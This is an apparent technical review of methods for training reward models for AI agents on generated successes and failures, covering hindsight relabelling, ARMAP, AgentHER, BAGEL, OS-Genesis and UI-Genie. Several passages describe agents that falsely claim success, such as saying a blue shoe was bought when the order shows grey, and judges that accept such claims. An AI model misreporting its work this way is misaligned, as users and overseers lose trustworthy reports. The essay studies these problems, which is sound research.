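# Training reward models for AI agents on synthetic successes and failures

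## Agents, reward models and the shortage of labelled failures

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions as it carries out a task. The model clicks a link, types into a form or issues a command, reads the result, and picks the next action. A reward model for such an agent is a separate model that scores whether a sequence of actions did what the user asked. Developers train reward models on correctly labelled examples of successful and failed attempts, which are expensive to collect. Some developers therefore have a language model generate the tasks, the successes, the failures and the labels.

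Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a blue canvas shoe under $40. The agent searches the shop, opens a product page and buys a grey canvas shoe for $35. The purchase meets the material and price requirements but not the colour requirement, so it fails.

The *intent*, written x, is the task in words, such as "buy a blue canvas shoe under $40". The *trajectory*, written h, is the record of the agent's actions and what it observed, such as page text and screenshots. The *policy* is the model that chooses the actions. In *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a method for training reward models on generated data, a trajectory of n actions contains n + 1 observations, because the agent sees the shop's front page before its first action. The *reward model* computes r = R(x, h), a single number that should be high when h fulfils x. The score depends on the intent as well as the trajectory,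 so buying a grey canvas shoe for under $40 should score low for the intent above but high for "buy a grey canvas shoe under $40".

### What a reward model is for

With a good reward model, a developer can get better results from an agent without changing the agent. In best-of-N sampling, the policy makes N separate attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so an attempt that ends in a blue shoe is chosen over the one that ends in the grey shoe. Tree search uses the score earlier. The program tries several actions from a given page, scores where they lead, and continues with the promising branches. If the branch with the grey shoe scores badly, the search goes back to the list of results. Chen and colleagues use both techniques. Neither needs access to the policy's weights, so a developer can use them with a commercial model rented from its owner. Both assume that attempts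 cost little, which is true in a simulated shop but not when each attempt makes a real purchase.

The score can also train the policy itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. *RLAnything* (2026) reports that a computer-use policy trained only on a reward model's step-by-step scores did better than one trained on human-written checking scripts. But errors in the scores carry over to the policy. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies for three simulated robot tasks with reward models of differing accuracy. They found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of the policy that learned from it. Three tasks in one simulator are limited evidence, but the result is unsurprising, since a policy that earns full reward for a mistake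 will keep making it.

### Why labels are scarce

Labelling trajectories by hand is slow. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three annotators read every screenshot and action in each trajectory, and sent disagreements to two senior reviewers. Labelling 1,019 trajectories took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes each. Sun and colleagues estimated that training would need two orders of magnitude more trajectories, which would take about 80,000 hours at the same rate.

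Success is often a matter of opinion, which is a reason for developers not to settle for one annotator and less checking. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and gets it through another. They assume that most users would accept this, though some would not. They also cite an agreement rate of 89.3% among the expert annotators of *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of over 1,300 labelled web trajectories.

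Scripts are faster once someone has written them. For the shoe, a script could look up the order in the shop's database and compare colour, material and price with the request. But a programmer has to write a new check for each task, and the check needs a live environment, so it cannot label trajectories recorded earlier. Sun and colleagues point out that many real tasks have no outcome that a script could test. Scripts also make mistakes. The rule-based checks in *AgentRewardBench* rejected many trajectories that the experts considered valid.

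Most large collections of recorded behaviour were gathered to train policies by imitation, where failures are of little use. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on AgentNet, a set of about 23,000 human demonstrations of different desktop tasks, most of them successful. It also drew on 23,000 attempts by 30 agents at the tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark with scripted checks. Only 32% of those attempts succeeded, but they cover just 361 tasks. Failures are also scarce in robotics data. Lee and colleagues started from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million robot demonstrations, and found that it consisted largely of successes. A reward model trained only on successes could fit all of its training data by giving every trajectory a high score.

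Another option is to ask an existing model for a verdict instead of training a reward model. Sun and colleagues tried this with 27 models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdict on 89.7% of the full set. On 284 hard cases its accuracy fell to 69.7%, about what a rule that fails every trajectory would score. Across the models, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. A typical error was to accept a run in which the agent falsely claims success, as if the shopping agent had ended with "I have bought the blue shoe" when it had not.

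More elaborate judges do better. Rosset and colleagues built one that lists criteria for each task and checks the screenshots against each criterion. They report that it wrongly accepts between 1% and 8% of failures, compared with 30% or more for earlier judges, and that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But these judges are expensive to run. One pass of Claude Opus 4.8 over the 1,019 trajectories cost around $100, so a million verdicts would cost around $100,000, and a training run can need millions. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) calls models and tools dozens of times to check one trajectory, so it is roughly ten times as expensive as a judge that answers in one call. A small reward model with nearly the same accuracy would be useful, but building one requires training data.

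### Hindsight experience replay

The idea of getting labels from an agent's failures is older than language-model agents. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, where the agent receives a signal only when it reaches its goal and so learns almost nothing while it keeps failing. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method therefore stores each attempt with the goal the agent was pursuing, and again with a goal it actually reached, which in the simplest version is the final state. The relabelled attempt is still valid training data because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds.

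The method needs a check f(s, g), which equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise, and a mapping m from states to goals such that f(s, m(s)) = 1 for every state s. The mapping takes the state where the agent ended up and returns a goal which that state satisfies, so the new label is correct by construction. For a robot arm that pushes a box across a table, m returns the position of the box.

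In one experiment, the agent had to turn a row of n bits into a target row by flipping one bit at a time, and it got a signal only when the two rows matched exactly. A standard algorithm could do this for rows of up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with hindsight relabelling. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), a standard algorithm solved none of them alone but solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling.

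Hindsight would turn the failed shoe purchase into a successful purchase of a grey canvas shoe. But the goal here is a sentence, which changes two things, according to Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*. First, many sentences fit one state. For example, "buy a grey shoe", "buy a canvas shoe under $40" and "spend $35" all describe the same order. Second, nobody has a formula for m, the mapping from a state to a sentence it satisfies, so a model has to write the sentence and may write a false one.

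Sumers and colleagues measured the effect of such errors. An agent in a simulated house picked up objects in about 10,000 trajectories, and Flamingo, a model that takes images and text, named the object in the last image of each. Only 54.7% of its answers contained the object's usual name, though this measure counts synonyms as misses, so the share of false answers may be lower. After retraining on these labels, the agent lifted the object named in the instruction in 64.4% of trials, up from 7.1%. An agent trained on perfect labels did so in 97.9%. The agent therefore learned most of the task from noisy labels, but succeeded about a third less often than it would have with perfect ones.

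Sumers and colleagues were training a policy. The labels have weaker support when the goal is to train a reward model, because the 2017 method relied on an exact check f, and a reward model is itself an attempt to learn f for goals in words. Unless the developer supplies an independent check, the only evidence for the labels is the judgement of the model that wrote them. A reward model also needs examples of failure. The original pairing of a request for a blue shoe with the purchase of a grey one would be an excellent example, provided that someone knows it failed. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing the method. They keep a successful episode and pair it with an instruction that it does not fulfil.

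### Judging and doing

Chen and colleagues base their approach on the premise that evaluation is easier than generation in most agent applications, and they cite work on computational complexity by Richard Karp (1975) and Moni Naor (1996) in support. In the Game of 24, one of their test environments, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 3, 5, 7 and 11, it takes some trial and error to find (7 − 3) × (11 − 5) but only a moment to check it. Shopping seems similar, since finding a blue canvas shoe under $40 takes searches, clicks and some backtracking, while checking the purchase takes three comparisons. If the premise holds, a model too weak to do a task reliably might still be able to judge attempts at it, and a small reward model could improve the choices of a much larger policy.

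The premise concerns how hard judging is, not whether a model will learn to judge from generated data, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. A trajectory may not contain everything a checker needs, whereas a solution to the Game of 24 does. If the agent never opened the page that gives the shoe's material, no judge can establish from the record that the shoe is canvas; *VeriCUA* abstains in such cases. Judging is also harder than the shoe example suggests when a failed run reads like a finished one. Sun and colleagues' results on hard cases show this for models far larger than the reward models discussed here.

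A reward model trained on generated data learns to reproduce the generator's labels, including the wrong ones. Even if every label is right, more than one rule may separate the generated successes from the generated failures, and some of those rules don't involve checking whether the agent completed the task. The fact that evaluation is easier than generation doesn't help a developer predict which rule the model will learn.

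### The process in outline

*ARMAP* trains a reward model without human labelling. The *generator*, a language model that writes the training data, looks at the environment and proposes an intent, and an agent acts on it. The generator then reads the resulting trajectory and rewrites the intent to match what the agent accomplished, which is hindsight relabelling in natural language. Next, it changes some of the actions to produce a second trajectory that fails the rewritten intent, and the developer trains the reward model to score the success above the failure.

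*Label noise* means training examples with the wrong label. For example, the generator mistakes the grey shoe for a blue one and records the purchase as a success. A *spurious cue*, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the agent did the task. If all the generated failures are shorter than the successes, the reward model can learn to score long trajectories higher without checking the shoe's colour against the request. *Distribution mismatch* is a systematic difference between the training trajectories and those the reward model scores in use. For example, the agent in the training data always buys the first shoe in the results, while a real agent opens six pages, goes back to the second and changes the size.

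## Relabelling a trajectory with the task it accomplished

In *ARMAP*, the generator writes an intent before the agent acts and refines it afterwards to sum up what the agent did. Chen and colleagues mainly use Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, as the generator. It proposes the original intent from a few example tasks and an observation, such as a shopping site's front page. If the agent then buys a grey shoe, "buy a blue canvas shoe under $40" might become "buy a grey canvas shoe under $40". The refined intent and the unchanged trajectory form the positive example. The paper describes no further check that the trajectory fulfils the refined intent.

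### The published prompts

The paper's appendix prints the prompts for ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does school science experiments in the rooms of a house. The prompt for generating intents contains a finished dialogue between a user and the agent with the task blanked out, and the model has to fill in the task. In the example, the agent mixes blue and yellow paint, and the restored task is to create green paint. The intent in this prompt comes from the trajectory alone, whereas in the main text the generator starts from an observation.

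To refine an intent, the model receives a trajectory and a description presented as a summary of what the agent did. The prompt includes instructions to add detail but none to check the description. In the example, a task to grow an apple gains a sentence about growing several plants and cross-pollinating them. If the description were "buy a blue canvas shoe" but the trajectory showed a grey one, a model that followed the prompt literally would add a size and a price and leave the colour wrong.

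Another prompt has the model propose a random task and then produce a trajectory that completes it, so the trajectory doesn't need relabelling. The prompt doesn't specify whether the simulator supplies the observations or the model makes them up, though the main text describes an agent acting in the environment. Chen and colleagues don't report how many positive examples came from each method.

Relabelling also leaves traces of the old task. WebShop, the simulated shop, prints the user's instruction at the top of every page, so a trajectory with a rewritten intent would still show the original in its observations. In the paper's one WebShop training example, the intent matches the instruction on the page, so either the generator left this intent alone or somebody edited the pages. The agent's written reasoning can also refer to the old task. For example, a trajectory relabelled as a success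 at buying a grey shoe might still contain "I should look for something blue".

### AgentHER: a second model as a check

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) passes relabelled intents through a second model before they enter the training data. The method trains policies rather than reward models, but it needs the same kind of label, that trajectory h fulfils intent x, and Ding measured how often this label was right. Ding started with 3,000 failed trajectories from WebArena, which hosts working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, and 5,000 from ToolBench, where agents answer requests by calling online services. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced these trajectories, and Ding chose a weak model to get varied failures.

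A failure detector first sorts each trajectory into one of six failure types: incomplete, constraint violation, wrong result, tool error, hallucination or off topic. It also decides whether the run contains anything worth relabelling and gives it a weight w between 0 and 1, where a low weight means a serious error. The detector drops runs that crashed without output and runs with w below 0.3, which can happen when the agent invents observations. Buying a grey shoe instead of a blue one violates a constraint but counts as a minor error, so that trajectory goes on to the next stage. The detector dropped 76% of the 363 WebArena runs in which the agent repeated one action at least three times.

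Next, GPT-4o mini lists what the agent achieved and what facts it came across. Its instructions are to include only what the observations show and to infer nothing. For the shoe, the list might read "found a grey canvas shoe, price $35, order confirmed." Errors in this list matter because the relabelling step uses the list, not the trajectory.

GPT-4o mini then writes a new request that would make the trajectory a perfect success, and gives a confidence score c₁ from 0 to 1. The request must sound like something a user would ask, make only claims that the observations support, and match the original request in complexity without referring to it. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different family, receives the new request and the full trajectory, with instructions to be conservative and not to defer to the relabeller. It returns its own confidence score c₂. The new request and trajectory enter the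 training data if c₁ and c₂ are both at least a threshold θ, which worked best at 0.5. Otherwise GPT-4o mini tries again, for up to three attempts in total.

The last stage formats each accepted pair for training. In one format, the new intent is the user's request and the trajectory is the response to imitate. Another is a preference pair that ranks the trajectory higher under the new intent than under the one the agent failed to fulfil. The weight w reduces the influence of trajectories with worse errors.

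The two models together accepted 71.5% of the WebArena failures and 75.5% of the ToolBench failures, compared with 78.0% and 82.5% for GPT-4o mini alone. Relabelling the WebArena trajectories cost $2.98 and yielded 2,144 pairs.

Three doctoral students then checked 200 relabelled pairs from each benchmark without seeing the confidence scores or the original request. By majority vote, they rated 94.1% of the WebArena pairs that passed one judge as valid, compared with 97.1% of those that passed both. The reported fall in label noise from 5.9% to 2.9% comes from these figures. On ToolBench, the valid share rose from 92.3% to 96.0%.

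The WebArena percentages correspond to 10 wrong labels out of 169 and 4 out of 137. If the smaller set lies within the larger one, as the totals suggest, the second judge removed 6 wrong labels and 26 correct ones. Losing those correct labels is sensible when failures are plentiful, but the evidence that the second judge halved the noise comes from only a few errors. The students also judged that 38.7% of the WebArena pairs rejected by the confidence filter were valid.

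Ding removed parts of the method one at a time and trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on each version of the data:

| Change to the method | Invalid labels | Held-out WebArena tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| The same model as both judges | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No severity weights | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| No failure detection | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |

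The confidence threshold excluded the most wrong labels. The policy completed 17.8% of the tasks when it learned from successful trajectories alone. Adding relabelled failures improved on that result, even when about one label in seven was wrong.

However, the procedure can keep an intent that only one judge has checked. Ding defines a valid intent as one that both judges accept, but if no attempt for a trajectory meets that standard, the method falls back on the attempt with the highest confidence score from GPT-4o mini (c₁), provided that c₁ is at least 0.8θ. In the published algorithm, only attempts with c₁ below θ can become the fallback, and the algorithm doesn't send those to Qwen. With θ at 0.5, an intent that GPT-4o mini rates at 0.45 can enter the data without Qwen's approval, while one that it rates at 0.9 is dropped if Qwen rejects it. Ding doesn't report how many pairs came from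 the fallback.

### Changing the trajectory as well as the intent

*ARMAP* and *AgentHER* leave the trajectory unchanged and write a task description to match it. This works poorly when no sensible task matches the trajectory. For example, an agent that opens three product pages, puts a shoe in the basket, takes it out and returns to the front page hasn't done anything a shopper would ask for.

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024) had already tried to avoid this problem in *BAGEL*. An agent explores a website without instructions. A labeller reads the trajectory and writes an intent, which an agent then attempts from the start. The labelling and the attempt are repeated on each new trajectory for up to five rounds, until a filter judges that intent and trajectory match. In the case above, the labeller might write "buy a grey canvas shoe", and the agent might buy one on the next attempt.

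If p_k(h) is the probability of trajectory h after k rounds, then

p_k(h) = Σ p_{k−1}(h′) · p_label(x | h′) · p_agent(h | x),

where the sum runs over all earlier trajectories h′ and intents x. A trajectory becomes common if the labeller tends to write intents that lead the agent to it. Aimless wandering dies out because no intent reliably produces it.

On ten tasks from MiniWoB++, a set of small practice web pages, an agent built on Google's PaLM 2 scored 46.8 on average without demonstrations, 53.0 with demonstrations that the labeller had described once, and 61.0 with demonstrations from repeated rounds. Murty and colleagues put the demonstrations in the agent's prompt instead of training on them. When they checked demonstrations by hand and removed those that didn't achieve their intent, performance rose by another 7 points, so some wrong demonstrations had passed the filter and done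 some harm. They used PaLM 2 for every part of the process, including the filter, and on MiniWoB++ they gave the filter only the first and last states of the page.

A policy can improve even when its training trajectories or demonstrations have the wrong intents attached. Murty and colleagues also tested their agent on ToolQA, a set of questions that require several tools. It scored 40.9 without demonstrations, 42.2 with them, and 41.4 when they shuffled the intents among the demonstrations in the prompt. In Ding's test, the policy completed 20.4% of tasks when the failed trajectories had random intents attached, more than the policy trained on successes alone. A policy can learn from a trajectory how a date picker or a search box works, whatever intent accompanies it. A reward model has to learn whether the intent and the trajectory match, so a gain for a policy doesn't show that the same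 labels would train a good reward model.

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from single actions. A program clicks, types and scrolls through an app or website, mostly by fixed rules, and records the screen before and after each action. GPT-4o turns each record into a small instruction, such as clicking a menu to display its options. It then proposes a larger task that could include that step, such as configuring the app's settings, and carries it out from the beginning. The paper calls this reverse task synthesis. In the shop, if a click revealed a list of colours, GPT-4o could propose the task "find a blue canvas shoe in size 9".

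The intents therefore involve functions that the app has, and can go beyond what an agent has already done. In one comparison, GPT-4o carried out these tasks and the same number of human-written ones, and policies learned more from these tasks than from the human-written ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that the human-written tasks sometimes didn't fit the live environment.

GPT-4o can fail at the task it has just proposed, so hindsight no longer ensures that the label is correct. *OS-Genesis* therefore has GPT-4o grade each trajectory from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence, using the list of steps and the last three screenshots. *OS-Genesis* keeps poor trajectories in the data but samples each trajectory in proportion to its grade during training, so one graded 5 comes up five times as often as one graded 1. This suits a policy, which can learn useful actions from an unfinished attempt,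 but training a reward model requires labels that show whether the attempt succeeded. The grades had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with those of human annotators, but this only measures agreement about which trajectories are better. It would be just as high if GPT-4o graded every trajectory one point too high.

### How relabelled intents go wrong

The most obvious error is an intent that claims more than the agent achieved. For example, the generator might write "buy a grey canvas shoe" when the agent put the shoe in the basket but never clicked "buy now". *ARMAP* and *BAGEL* make this mistake more likely because their prompts ask the model to restore or guess the instruction that the agent received, which matches what the agent did only if the trajectory succeeded. An agent that typed "blue canvas shoe" into the search box and bought a grey one had probably been told to buy a blue one,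 so the best guess at the instruction is an intent that the trajectory doesn't fulfil.

The ScienceWorld example that Chen and colleagues print is labelled a success but, as printed, fails its task. The task is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a green box in the kitchen, but the trajectory ends once the agent has focused on the jug. The last steps may have been lost when the example was shortened for print.

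An intent can also be accurate but describe clicks instead of what the user wants. "Type 'canvas shoe' into the search box, open the third result and click 'buy now'" accurately describes a purchase, but no shopper would phrase the request that way. A reward model trained on many such intents could learn to check the actions one by one. That would not help it with a real request, which states the result but not the steps. The wording of the prompts encourages such intents. Murty and colleagues prompt for an instruction to which every action contributes, and *ARMAP*'s refinement step prompts for more detail about a trajectory that is already complete. *OS-Genesis* starts with descriptions of this kind, so it needs a further step to get from a click to a larger task.

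Vague labels are harder to catch than inaccurate ones. "Look at some shoes" correctly describes almost every trajectory in the shop, including the failed purchase, so a reward model learns almost nothing from it. If the generator then tries to write a failure for the same intent, the result will probably fulfil it too. Checks for accuracy don't help, because Ding's second judge and the human annotators had to decide whether the trajectory fulfilled the request, and for a vague request it does. Asking the relabeller to match the complexity of the original request is a better safeguard, but Ding doesn't report measuring whether the relabeller did so.

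Finally, the generator may rely on the agent's own account of what happened. For example, if the agent ends with "I have bought the blue canvas shoe", the generator may write an intent to buy a blue shoe even though the order page shows a grey one. Using only the observations, as *AgentHER*'s extraction step does, should prevent many such errors. *BAGEL*'s prompt for question-answering tasks makes them more likely, because it presents the agent's answer as the last of the tool outputs. If the agent miscalculates and answers 300, its labeller writes a question that treats 300 as the correct answer.

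### Why two judges can make the same mistake

Suppose each of two judges accepts 20% of the wrong intents. Both will accept only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they make the same mistakes, in which case the second judge adds nothing. Ding's results lie in between. Using a second judge from a different model family left 2.9% noise, compared with 4.4% when the same model was used twice, so differences in training removed some of the shared mistakes. But the second judge apparently also accepted 4 of the 10 wrong labels in the WebArena sample.

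Two different models can make the same mistake for several reasons. They read the same record, so a misleading confirmation page misleads both, and neither can recover what the record leaves out. They also tend to err in the same direction. Most of the mistakes in the *OSReward* tests were wrong acceptances.

One of Ding's examples of a good relabelling seems to contain an error that both judges missed. A user asks for the open issues in a software project that have had no updates for 30 days. The agent retrieves 11 open issues, narrows them to the eight with recent updates, and reports that none are stale, apparently overlooking the other three. The relabelled intent is to list all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and dates. Both judges accept it, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, on the grounds that the trajectory returned all 11. The full list appeared on a page the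 agent visited, but the agent's final answer covers only eight issues, so a user who made the new request would not have got what they asked for.

In the other printed example, the new intent asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu. The stated reason for accepting it is that the agent found one rated at least 4.5, which doesn't show that this restaurant is the best-rated.

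Such mistakes weaken the argument that a little noise does no harm. Ding calculates that the expected gain from relabelling is at least pΔ − (1 − p)ε, where p is the share of valid labels, Δ is the gain from a perfect judge, and ε is the most harm that one wrong label can do. With p = 0.971, the gain stays positive as long as ε is no more than about 33 times Δ. The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent from one pair to the next, and Ding presents it as a plausibility argument, not a guarantee. If the judges regularly treat "appeared on the screen" as "given to the user", a reward model could learn the same false rule and be wrong about most requests for a list, even though the overall noise stays at 3%.

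Human annotators are a better check because their mistakes probably differ more from the models' mistakes. But they still judge from the recorded trajectory, so they can't catch an error that doesn't show up in it.

### The tasks that go missing

Even with perfect labels, relabelled intents would be a skewed sample of what users want. If a trajectory has probability q(x) of happening to fulfil intent x, then N trajectories contain about N · q(x) successes for that intent. An agent that usually takes the first result will produce many successes for "Buy a canvas shoe" but almost none for "Buy the cheapest blue canvas shoe with free returns". Relabelling can't produce a success at a task no agent has completed.

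For some intents, the record is also insufficient. An agent may buy the cheapest shoe by luck, but a careful relabeller can't justify writing "cheapest" unless the agent looked at the others. Requests that involve a comparison, a complete list or the absence of something should therefore be rarer among relabelled intents than among real ones. Both of Ding's printed examples fit this pattern, with a new intent that is easier than the old one. The request for stale issues lost its 30-day condition, and the restaurant request lost its requirements for a Michelin star and opening hours after 9 pm on Sundays.

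Ding did analyse the distribution of goals, with more encouraging results. Ding grouped intents by meaning into 18 clusters and compared the 2,144 relabelled intents with the 500 from successful trajectories. The successes covered 11 clusters and the relabelled intents 14, adding price-range comparison, cross-domain search and conditional retrieval. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the intents spread over the clusters, rose from 1.83 to 2.47, which is equivalent to going from an even spread over about 6 clusters to an even spread over about 12.

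This shows that relabelling broadens the data compared with keeping only successes, but not whether hard tasks are under-represented. The relabelled set is four times as large, so it would probably cover more clusters anyway. The clusters also group intents by subject, so an easy and a hard price comparison may well fall into the same one. A more direct test would compare each relabelled intent with the request the agent failed and count how many of the request's conditions remain.

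Other figures in these papers do suggest a skew. Ding repeated the procedure with failures from the newly trained policy, and the share that could be relabelled fell from 71.5% to 68.4% and then 66.0%. Ding attributes this to a better policy failing at harder tasks, which leaves less to salvage. The gains from each round shrank faster, from 8.7 points to 1.4 and then 0.3.

In *BAGEL*, all the demonstrations for a flight-booking page were for flights in December, but the test used dates throughout the year. The demonstrations for a search page included opening the second result, but the test tasks involved results such as the ninth, which requires the agent to keep count across pages. Murty and colleagues reported only a modest improvement there.

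The problem remains when intents are written before the agent acts, because a model still has to carry them out. GPT-4o, which performs the tasks in *OS-Genesis*, completed 23.7% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, and 16.3% of those it attempted in WebArena. *OS-Genesis* acknowledges that GPT-4o's ability limits how many successful trajectories the method can produce. The web tasks in *OS-Genesis* were also short, averaging 4.5 steps, compared with 8.7 for tasks that GPT-4o proposed after seeing only the first screen.

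Demanding requests still appear in *AgentHER*'s preference pairs, which always rank the request the agent failed below the one written to fit the trajectory. If a developer trained a reward model on these pairs, the harder requests would appear mostly as failures. The model could then get many pairs right by giving low scores to requests with many conditions, regardless of what the agent did.

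## Producing trajectories that fail the task

Relabelling produces *positives*, trajectories labelled as fulfilling their intent. A reward model also needs *negatives*, trajectories labelled as failing to fulfil it. Developers obtain negatives in four ways: a language model writes or alters a trajectory, a program corrupts a successful trajectory by fixed rules, a model attaches a different intent to a successful trajectory, or agents attempt tasks and the developer collects the failures.

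Negatives differ in how much a reward model can learn from them. Take the intent "buy a blue canvas shoe under $40". If the agent never leaves the front page, a reward model can reject the trajectory just by checking whether the agent bought anything. To reject a trajectory in which the agent buys a grey canvas shoe for $35, it has to compare the colour on the order page with the colour in the request. This second trajectory is a *near miss*, a negative that meets most but not all of the intent's requirements. Near misses are harder to produce correctly, because a small change to a successful trajectory or its intent may leave the task accomplished.

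### Writing or altering the trajectory

Chen and colleagues give two accounts of how the generator in *ARMAP* turns a success into a failure. In their overview of the method, the modified actions run in the environment, which returns new observations. But the prompt in their appendix has a language model write the whole failing trajectory. The example in that prompt includes observations, such as a description of a hallway and a message that a door is already open, so a generator that followed it would make up observations instead of getting them from the simulator. The README for their code covers training and evaluating the reward model but not generating the data, so it doesn't show which account is correct.

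The training pairs printed in the appendix suggest that at least some of the actions were run. The negative for WebShop includes a product code, a price, a list of options and a screenshot. In the negative for ScienceWorld, the agent connects a painting to the kitchen, and the reply says that terminal 1 on the painting is now connected to terminal 1 on the kitchen. A language model would be unlikely to produce that reply, but a simulator with general rules for electrical connections might well return it. Both accounts would be true if the generator drafted a trajectory and Chen and colleagues then ran only its actions.

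Running the actions guarantees genuine observations, but it doesn't guarantee that the attempt fails. An agent that opens the second search result instead of the first may find another blue canvas shoe under $40 and so complete the task. A generator that writes the observations can ensure that the order page shows a grey shoe, but it can also write things that would never happen, such as a grey shoe appearing after the agent selected blue. A reward model could then learn to recognise impossible pages instead of failed tasks.

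The prompt requires a trajectory that obeys the rules of the environment but misses at least one of the task's requirements. The trajectory may miss all of them, so the generator can write easy failures. In the prompt's example, the task concerns apple plants outside, and the agent goes into the kitchen. The attempt fails only if the agent never goes on to reach the plants. Chen and colleagues don't describe a separate check that the altered trajectory fails.

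The printed negatives vary a lot in how hard they are to reject. The WebShop intent is to buy two speaker units with 4 ohm impedance and 6 watts of power for under $50. In the negative, the agent opens a listing from the same brand that comes in 10, 15 and 20 watts, and buys it for $42.66. This is a good near miss because the impedance and price are right but the power is wrong. The ScienceWorld negative is much easier to reject, because the agent connects itself to a bathtub and gets an error message. In the Game of 24 negative, the player ends with 4 instead of 24 after miscalculating −2 × 2 as 4.

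The most common mistake Chen and colleagues found in their trained reward models was overlooking one condition in an intent that had several. They suggest adding training data with more complex and detailed conditions. A shortage of near misses would explain the mistake, though they don't report what share of their negatives were near misses.

Producing the data takes few tokens (words or parts of words). Chen and colleagues used an average of 2,728 tokens per pair to generate 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 625 per pair for 4,064 pairs for ScienceWorld, and 339 per pair for 37,885 pairs for the Game of 24.

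### Corrupting a success by rule

A program can also damage a recorded success without using a language model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *UI-Genie* for a reward model that judges phone agents. The model receives the task, the last five screenshots, a summary of earlier steps and a proposed action, and judges whether the action is correct. One possible action is to declare the task complete. Judging that action amounts to judging the whole trajectory, so the model can score both steps and outcomes.

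The failed trajectories were made by corrupting successful ones according to three rules. Early truncation stops the trajectory partway, as if the shopping agent had put the shoe in the basket and quit. Cross-task substitution replaces a stretch of the trajectory with actions from a different task in the same app, such as changing the delivery address. Redundant continuation adds unnecessary steps after the task is complete, to imitate an agent that doesn't notice it has finished.

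These rules take almost no work to apply, but they apply regardless of what the removed or added steps accomplished. Truncation produces a failure only if the missing part contained something the task required. If the agent bought the shoe and then scrolled down the confirmation page, cutting the last step leaves a successful purchase. Substitution may likewise replace only steps that the task didn't need. Nobody runs the substituted actions, so the screenshots can also jump from one page to another in a way no real app would.

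Whether redundant continuation counts as failure depends on what the reward model is for. If an agent buys the blue shoe a user asked for and then keeps browsing, the user still gets the shoe. Labeling the trajectory a failure makes sense if the aim is to teach an agent when to stop. But if the reward model should score whether the trajectory fulfilled the user's intent, that label is wrong unless the extra steps undid the purchase.

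Xiao and colleagues also applied rules to single actions. They trained an initial agent, sampled its actions on recorded tasks, and compared each action with the recorded one. The types of action had to match, a tap had to land inside the correct element, and typed text had to have the same meaning. This produces realistic mistakes because an agent proposed them. But a recording shows only one way to do the task. If the person tapped a search icon and the agent pressed Enter, the rule would count the agent's action as wrong even though both start the search. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026), a later reward-model system for agents that operate apps, makes the related criticism that fixed rules for checking trajectories adapt poorly when the environment changes.

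Xiao and colleagues looked for *hard negatives*, wrong actions that a reward model classifies as correct. They had a language model generate possible actions from descriptions of what the elements on a screen do. They then ran an initial reward model on the examples and kept the negatives it accepted. Training on these should correct the model's mistakes more efficiently than training on failures it already rejects.

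The full dataset has about 517,000 examples, roughly 232,000 positive and 284,000 negative. About 458,000 came from three existing datasets of phone tasks, and the other 59,000 came from agents exploring apps. Xiao and colleagues break the numbers down by source and not by method, so the counts don't show how much each kind of corruption contributed. Many of the examples are judgements of a single action, so the number of distinct trajectories is much smaller.

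For *PROGRM* (2025), a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University combined real and synthetic data on a smaller scale. They collected 7,725 trajectories by running two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini, on tasks in the WikiHow app. They then added synthetic data, including mismatched instructions and random walks, which brought the total to 10,438 trajectories, with 5,729 successes and 4,709 failures. The team aimed to balance the number of steps from successful and failed trajectories. Balancing the number of trajectories would not ensure this if failures ran longer than successes.

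A random walk is a series of actions chosen without regard to the task. Labelling it a failure is almost certainly correct when the intent is detailed, because random clicks rarely lead to the purchase of a blue canvas shoe under $40. The label is less reliable for an intent such as "open an article", which a few random taps may well fulfil. Random walks are also easy to recognise, so a reward model learns little from them about comparing an outcome with a request.

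### Keeping the trajectory and changing the intent

*Counterfactual relabelling* keeps a successful trajectory but replaces the original intent with one that the trajectory does not fulfil. If an agent bought a blue canvas shoe for $35, the new intent might be to buy a leather shoe. No one has to run the agent again, and every observation is genuine.

Lee and colleagues applied this to videos of successful robot demonstrations. They had a vision-language model, which takes images and text, describe each video in detail. They then used a series of language-model calls to propose instructions that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all. Finally, they used a vision-language model to check that each instruction was coherent, fitted the scene and deserved its proposed score. In one example, the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The video would count as partial progress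 on an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot moved the pepper, and as no progress on an instruction to clean the pot.

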